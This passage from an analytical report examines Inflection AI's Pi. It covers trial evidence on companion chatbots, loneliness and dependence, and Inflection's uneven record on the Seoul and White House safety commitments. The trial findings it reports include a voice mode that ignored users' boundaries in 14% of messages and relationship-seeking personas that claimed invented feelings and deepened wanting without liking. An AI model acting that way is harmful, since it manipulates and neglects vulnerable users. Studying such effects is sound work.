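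The engaging voice is the closest thing in the trial to Pi. At equal levels of use, people who had it were a little less lonely and less dependent than those who used text, but the advantage shrank with longer use. Although the engaging voice sounded attentive, an automated check found that it ignored the user's boundaries, for example by missing signs of discomfort, in 14% of its messages, compared with 3% for text. The researchers suspect that interruptions in spoken conversation were part of the cause.

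These results are a reason to watch heavy users most closely. Inflection capped free use in 2024, which limited the heaviest users, but it did so to save money.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues, at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, came closer to isolating the effect of a chatbot's personality. They made five versions of one model, from cold and formal to strongly "relationship-seeking". The warmer versions joked, claimed feelings and experiences, confided in the user and showed interest in the relationship. Pi's question about the muffaletta would count as showing interest, but if Pi claimed to have eaten one, it would be inventing an experience. About 2,000 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

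In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. But the relationship-seeking versions left people 6 points sadder when conversations ended and more interested in having an AI companion in future. They made no detectable difference to emotional health, loneliness or social connection. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, one additional person will come to want the chatbot more while liking it less. For people who also discuss emotional subjects with it, the estimate is one in 11. Moderate warmth had the strongest effects, so reducing the warmth slightly would not necessarily help.

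The trial also tested memory, the feature that had impressed White. Half of the versions could use the person's earlier conversations. Participants noticed this and saw those versions as slightly more like a friend, but memory did not make the chatbot more engaging or helpful, or improve participants' wellbeing. The memory in the trial was simpler than what Inflection describes for Pi Journeys, so a better system might have a greater effect.

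The evidence on whether companion chatbots are addictive is mixed. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a trial in which people spent three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

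White responds to the worry about loneliness by saying that Pi should direct people towards each other. At the July 2026 launch, he said Inflection was building AI that "brings you closer to the people in your life", and VentureBeat's summary describes Pi Journeys as a way to support human contact without replacing it. This is probably the right aim. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (2026), Li, Folk and colleagues assigned 296 first-semester university students to text a randomly chosen fellow student, text a chatbot designed to be as supportive as possible, or write a short journal entry every day for two weeks. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal, as UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports. If Pi persuaded a lonely user to text a friend,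 that message might do more good than the conversation with Pi.

Talking to Pi could also have the opposite effect if it takes up time or energy that would have gone to friends. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed users of Character.AI twice, about a year apart, found that sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower wellbeing. The study cannot establish which came first as firmly as a trial could, and only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey.

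Inflection does not appear to have published any evidence that Pi brings people closer together. The first Labs report is about which tools consumers use and what they want from them. Inflection AI's *Shaping the future of Personal Intelligence* lists mostly technical research topics, such as voice, more efficient fine-tuning and making smaller models from larger ones. One topic, "multi-user dynamics", might eventually involve relationships between people. A simple way to test the effect directly would be to give Pi Journeys to a random half of the people who sign up, make the rest wait two months, and ask both groups how often they saw or called their friends.

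## Trust and the Seoul safety commitments

Pi Journeys depends on users telling Pi about their families and their worries, so they need to trust the company that runs it. White told Tech Brew in March 2025 that trust takes "so long to earn, and you can lose it in seconds". People need even more trust when an assistant starts acting for them, because a wrong bank transfer may be hard to undo, while a bad restaurant recommendation does little harm. Hoffman's podcast Possible advertised White's 2024 episode with the question of how to build enough trust for AI to "take agency on our behalf", which is the show's wording, not White's.

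### Public benefit status and the Character.AI warning

In the Tech Brew interview, White based his case for trusting Inflection on its status as a public benefit corporation, whose directors have to weigh a public purpose as well as profit. He said this status means "that we get to have a discussion", and that it lets people ask "Why should we trust you?" and how they can know that Inflection won't "just make some decision and abandon us".

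That benefit is modest, since anyone can ask any company the same questions. The legal duty falls on Inflection's directors, and White did not explain what a customer or a Pi user could do about a bad answer. The question about abandonment was fair, because Inflection had considered phasing out the consumer version of Pi the year before. Being able to download their conversations probably protected users better than the company's legal status did.

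White cited Character.AI, a service where people chat with AI characters, as a warning. He said it had "some really bad incidents" that were bad for people and "also really bad for the AI industry". He argued that public benefit status lets a company make choices that are better for society and often better for the business too.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) mentions lawsuits over the deaths of minors and serious revenue problems. According to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026), families claimed that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service. The bankruptcy fits White's view that harming users is bad for business, though the company might have failed even without the lawsuits.

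White's argument about legal status has less support. He named no decision in which Inflection's status as a public benefit corporation had made Pi safer. His example was offering Pi for free, which is generous but also exposes more people to any harm Pi does.

### What Inflection promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, the day after White set out the new business plan, Inflection AI and 15 other companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gave each company until the next summit, in France in February 2025, to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks.

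Each company promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it had chosen them and give specific examples. It also promised to describe its safeguards and what it would do if a model reached a threshold. If no safeguard could bring the risk back below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. It would report publicly on how it was carrying out these commitments, except where reporting would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, and explain what part outsiders played in checking them.

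METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes a typical threshold from Anthropic's policy, which a model reaches if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use biological or other weapons of mass destruction. A developer would test for this before release. If the model reached the threshold, the developer might train it to refuse dangerous requests, protect its weights better against theft, and test again. If the risk was still too high, the developer would not release the model.

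White does not appear to have commented publicly on the signing. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) quotes Hoffman on Inflection's behalf. He called the commitments "a crucial step forward" and looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" in France. The signature is therefore best treated as the company's, although White was its chief executive both when it signed and when the deadline passed.

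### The 2023 safety policy

Hoffman may have had an existing document in mind. The British announcement asked only companies without a framework to produce one, and Inflection AI's *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* had come out on 30 October 2023, when Suleyman was in charge.

The policy rejected the industry's habit of launching a product and fixing it later. An in-house safety team, independent of the product and technical teams, reviewed each model before launch and could delay or block it. Outside experts helped with red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Some were mental health professionals who tested how models handled difficult conversations, and another project looked at whether the models posed a biosecurity risk. After launch, the safety team watched for misuse around the clock, and "tripwire" systems alerted an on-call expert to suspicious behaviour. Security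 researchers could report weaknesses for a reward through a small, invitation-only bug bounty.

The policy was nearly seven months older than the Seoul Commitments, and it meets some of them better than others:

| What signatories promised in Seoul | What the 2023 policy contained | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment and, where appropriate, during training | Internal review and outside red-teaming before any public launch, and checks as models grew | Mostly |
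| Define intolerable risks, with reasons and examples | Unpublished internal standards on harmful information, hateful conduct and explicit content | No |
| Explain how safeguards will keep risks below the thresholds | Monitoring, access limits and blocking of malicious users, but no thresholds | Partly |
| Stop development or deployment if safeguards fall short | A model that fails review cannot launch, but its development may continue | Partly |
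| Assign responsibility and resources | An independent safety team with real authority | Mostly |
| Report publicly and explain the role of outsiders | A website listing known limitations, and outside testers, but no outside check on whether Inflection follows the policy | Partly |

The missing thresholds are the biggest gap, because other parts of a framework depend on them. Inflection investigated biosecurity, for example, but did not state what result would have stopped a launch, so an outsider could not have told whether the company was keeping its commitments.

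It is also doubtful how much of the policy survived the Microsoft deal. Inflection had about 12 people in May 2024, hardly enough to staff a dedicated round-the-clock monitoring team alongside its other work. The company later grew again, but it does not seem to have explained which of the 2023 practices continued.

For a product like Pi, the work with mental health professionals may matter more than anything in the Seoul text. The lawsuits against Character.AI concerned vulnerable young people talking with a chatbot, and a company could fully follow a framework on biological weapons and still miss that danger. In its 2023 policy, Inflection promised psychological and social research on AI as an "empathetic companion", with results to appear at the start of 2024, but it is unclear whether any did.

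### No published framework

METR, a non-profit that researches the safety of frontier models, tracks which companies have published a framework. Its undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names Inflection among six signatories that had not, along with Mistral AI, Zhipu AI, 01.AI, Minimax and the Technology Innovation Institute. At that time, 20 companies had signed and 12 had published a framework. In its December 2025 review, ten months after the deadline, METR still counted 12 published policies, none of them Inflection's. Inflection does not appear to have published one since.

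METR does not explain why it doesn't count Inflection's 2023 policy. But it also declined to count a summary of IBM's existing governance practices, because IBM had not published a framework for managing severe risks. The same objection would apply to Inflection's policy.

Inflection was not alone. In February 2025, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) found that most of the original 16 signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the 12 published frameworks and found them so vague that it was hard to determine whether companies had kept their commitments. A company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would score only 54%, three times the median. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that expert reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI,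 Google DeepMind and Meta had since weakened or dropped commitments to pause development at specified danger points.

Still, the reviewers could criticize those changes only because the four companies had put their commitments in writing. Inflection has published no thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has changed any.

### The White House commitments

Inflection had made similar promises before White arrived. In July 2023 it was one of the first seven companies to sign voluntary commitments on AI safety at the White House. In *The precautionary principle* (2023), a post from the day of the announcement, the company wrote that powerful AI systems must "always remain under meaningful human control". The Seoul signatories reaffirmed many of the same practices, including red-teaming and protecting model weights.

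Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what 16 companies had done about their White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own public documents up to the end of 2024. A company earned a point for each indicator that the documents showed it had met. Two researchers scored every indicator separately. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

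Inflection scored 11 out of 30 points (36.7%), below the average of 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13.3%. Inflection had the lowest score of the first seven signatories, 30 percentage points behind Amazon and Meta, the next lowest.

The full version of *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* gives reasons for each score. Inflection received four points automatically because they concern the labelling of AI-generated sound and images, which its main models did not produce. Without those, it scored 7 out of 26. Of the companies assessed, only Inflection and Google could show that they had given their safety teams real power. Inflection also earned points for its bug bounty and for working with Thorn, a child-protection organization. It got nothing for red-teaming, because it had not shown that its tests covered the full range of risks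 in the commitments, and nothing for reporting the results of safety tests.

Inflection also scored zero on protecting model weights, as did ten other companies. It restricted access to data and code, but the researchers found no statement about the weights. Protecting the weights has become more important now that Inflection installs models on customers' machines.

A low score does not prove that Inflection broke its commitments, because most of the White House commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, and Inflection may have done more than it documented. The score also does not reflect White's leadership alone. The period it covers includes nine months of his tenure, but the bug bounty, the list of limitations and the safety team's powers all come from the 2023 policy. Without that policy, which Suleyman's team wrote, the score would probably have been even lower.

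For the first anniversary of the commitments in July 2024, during White's time at Inflection, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the first seven signatories how they had carried out the commitments. Wang and colleagues report that six answered and Inflection did not. The company was very small then and may have lacked the staff to reply. But White later said that public benefit status invites this sort of question.

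### Whether the promise still applies

Inflection could reply that the Seoul promise no longer covers anything it makes. The commitments apply only to frontier AI, meaning models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Inflection stopped competing to build the largest systems, and it published no test scores that would put Inflection 3.0 close to the most advanced models. The danger from the missing framework is probably small too, because a stronger model whose safeguards failed would give more help to someone seeking a biological weapon.

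The date of the signature weakens this defence. By 21 May 2024, Inflection's frontier laboratory had already gone to Microsoft and its new business plan was public. If the promise did not apply to Inflection in February 2025, it hardly applied when Inflection signed. Yet the UK government presented the signatories as "the most significant AI technology companies around the world", and Inflection shared in the credit.

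The defence is also hard to reconcile with White's description of Inflection's new models as "state-of-the-art", which he gave Tech Brew a month after the deadline. Either the models matched the best of the time and the framework was overdue, or White was overselling them. He could say that Inflection still knew how to train a frontier model but had chosen not to, which would be consistent with his comments on the race. In that case, the company should have said clearly that it no longer considered itself bound by the commitments.

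The Seoul text lets signatories change their approach as the science develops, provided they publicly explain the change and their reasons. METR offers a sample framework for companies whose models are not yet at the frontier. Inflection could use it to state how far its models trail the leaders and what test result would make it start checking for severe risks. Cohere, another developer that sells mainly to businesses, did publish a framework, which METR says focuses more on problems such as malware and discriminatory outputs than on catastrophe. Cohere's example shows that a company does not have to be racing towards AGI to write one.

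The law is unlikely to force Inflection to do the same. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires a "large frontier developer" to publish and follow a framework. The term covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold for its framework requirement, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Inflection does not publish its revenue, but with the roughly 70 employees it had in late 2024, it would need more than $7 million in revenue per employee to reach that threshold.
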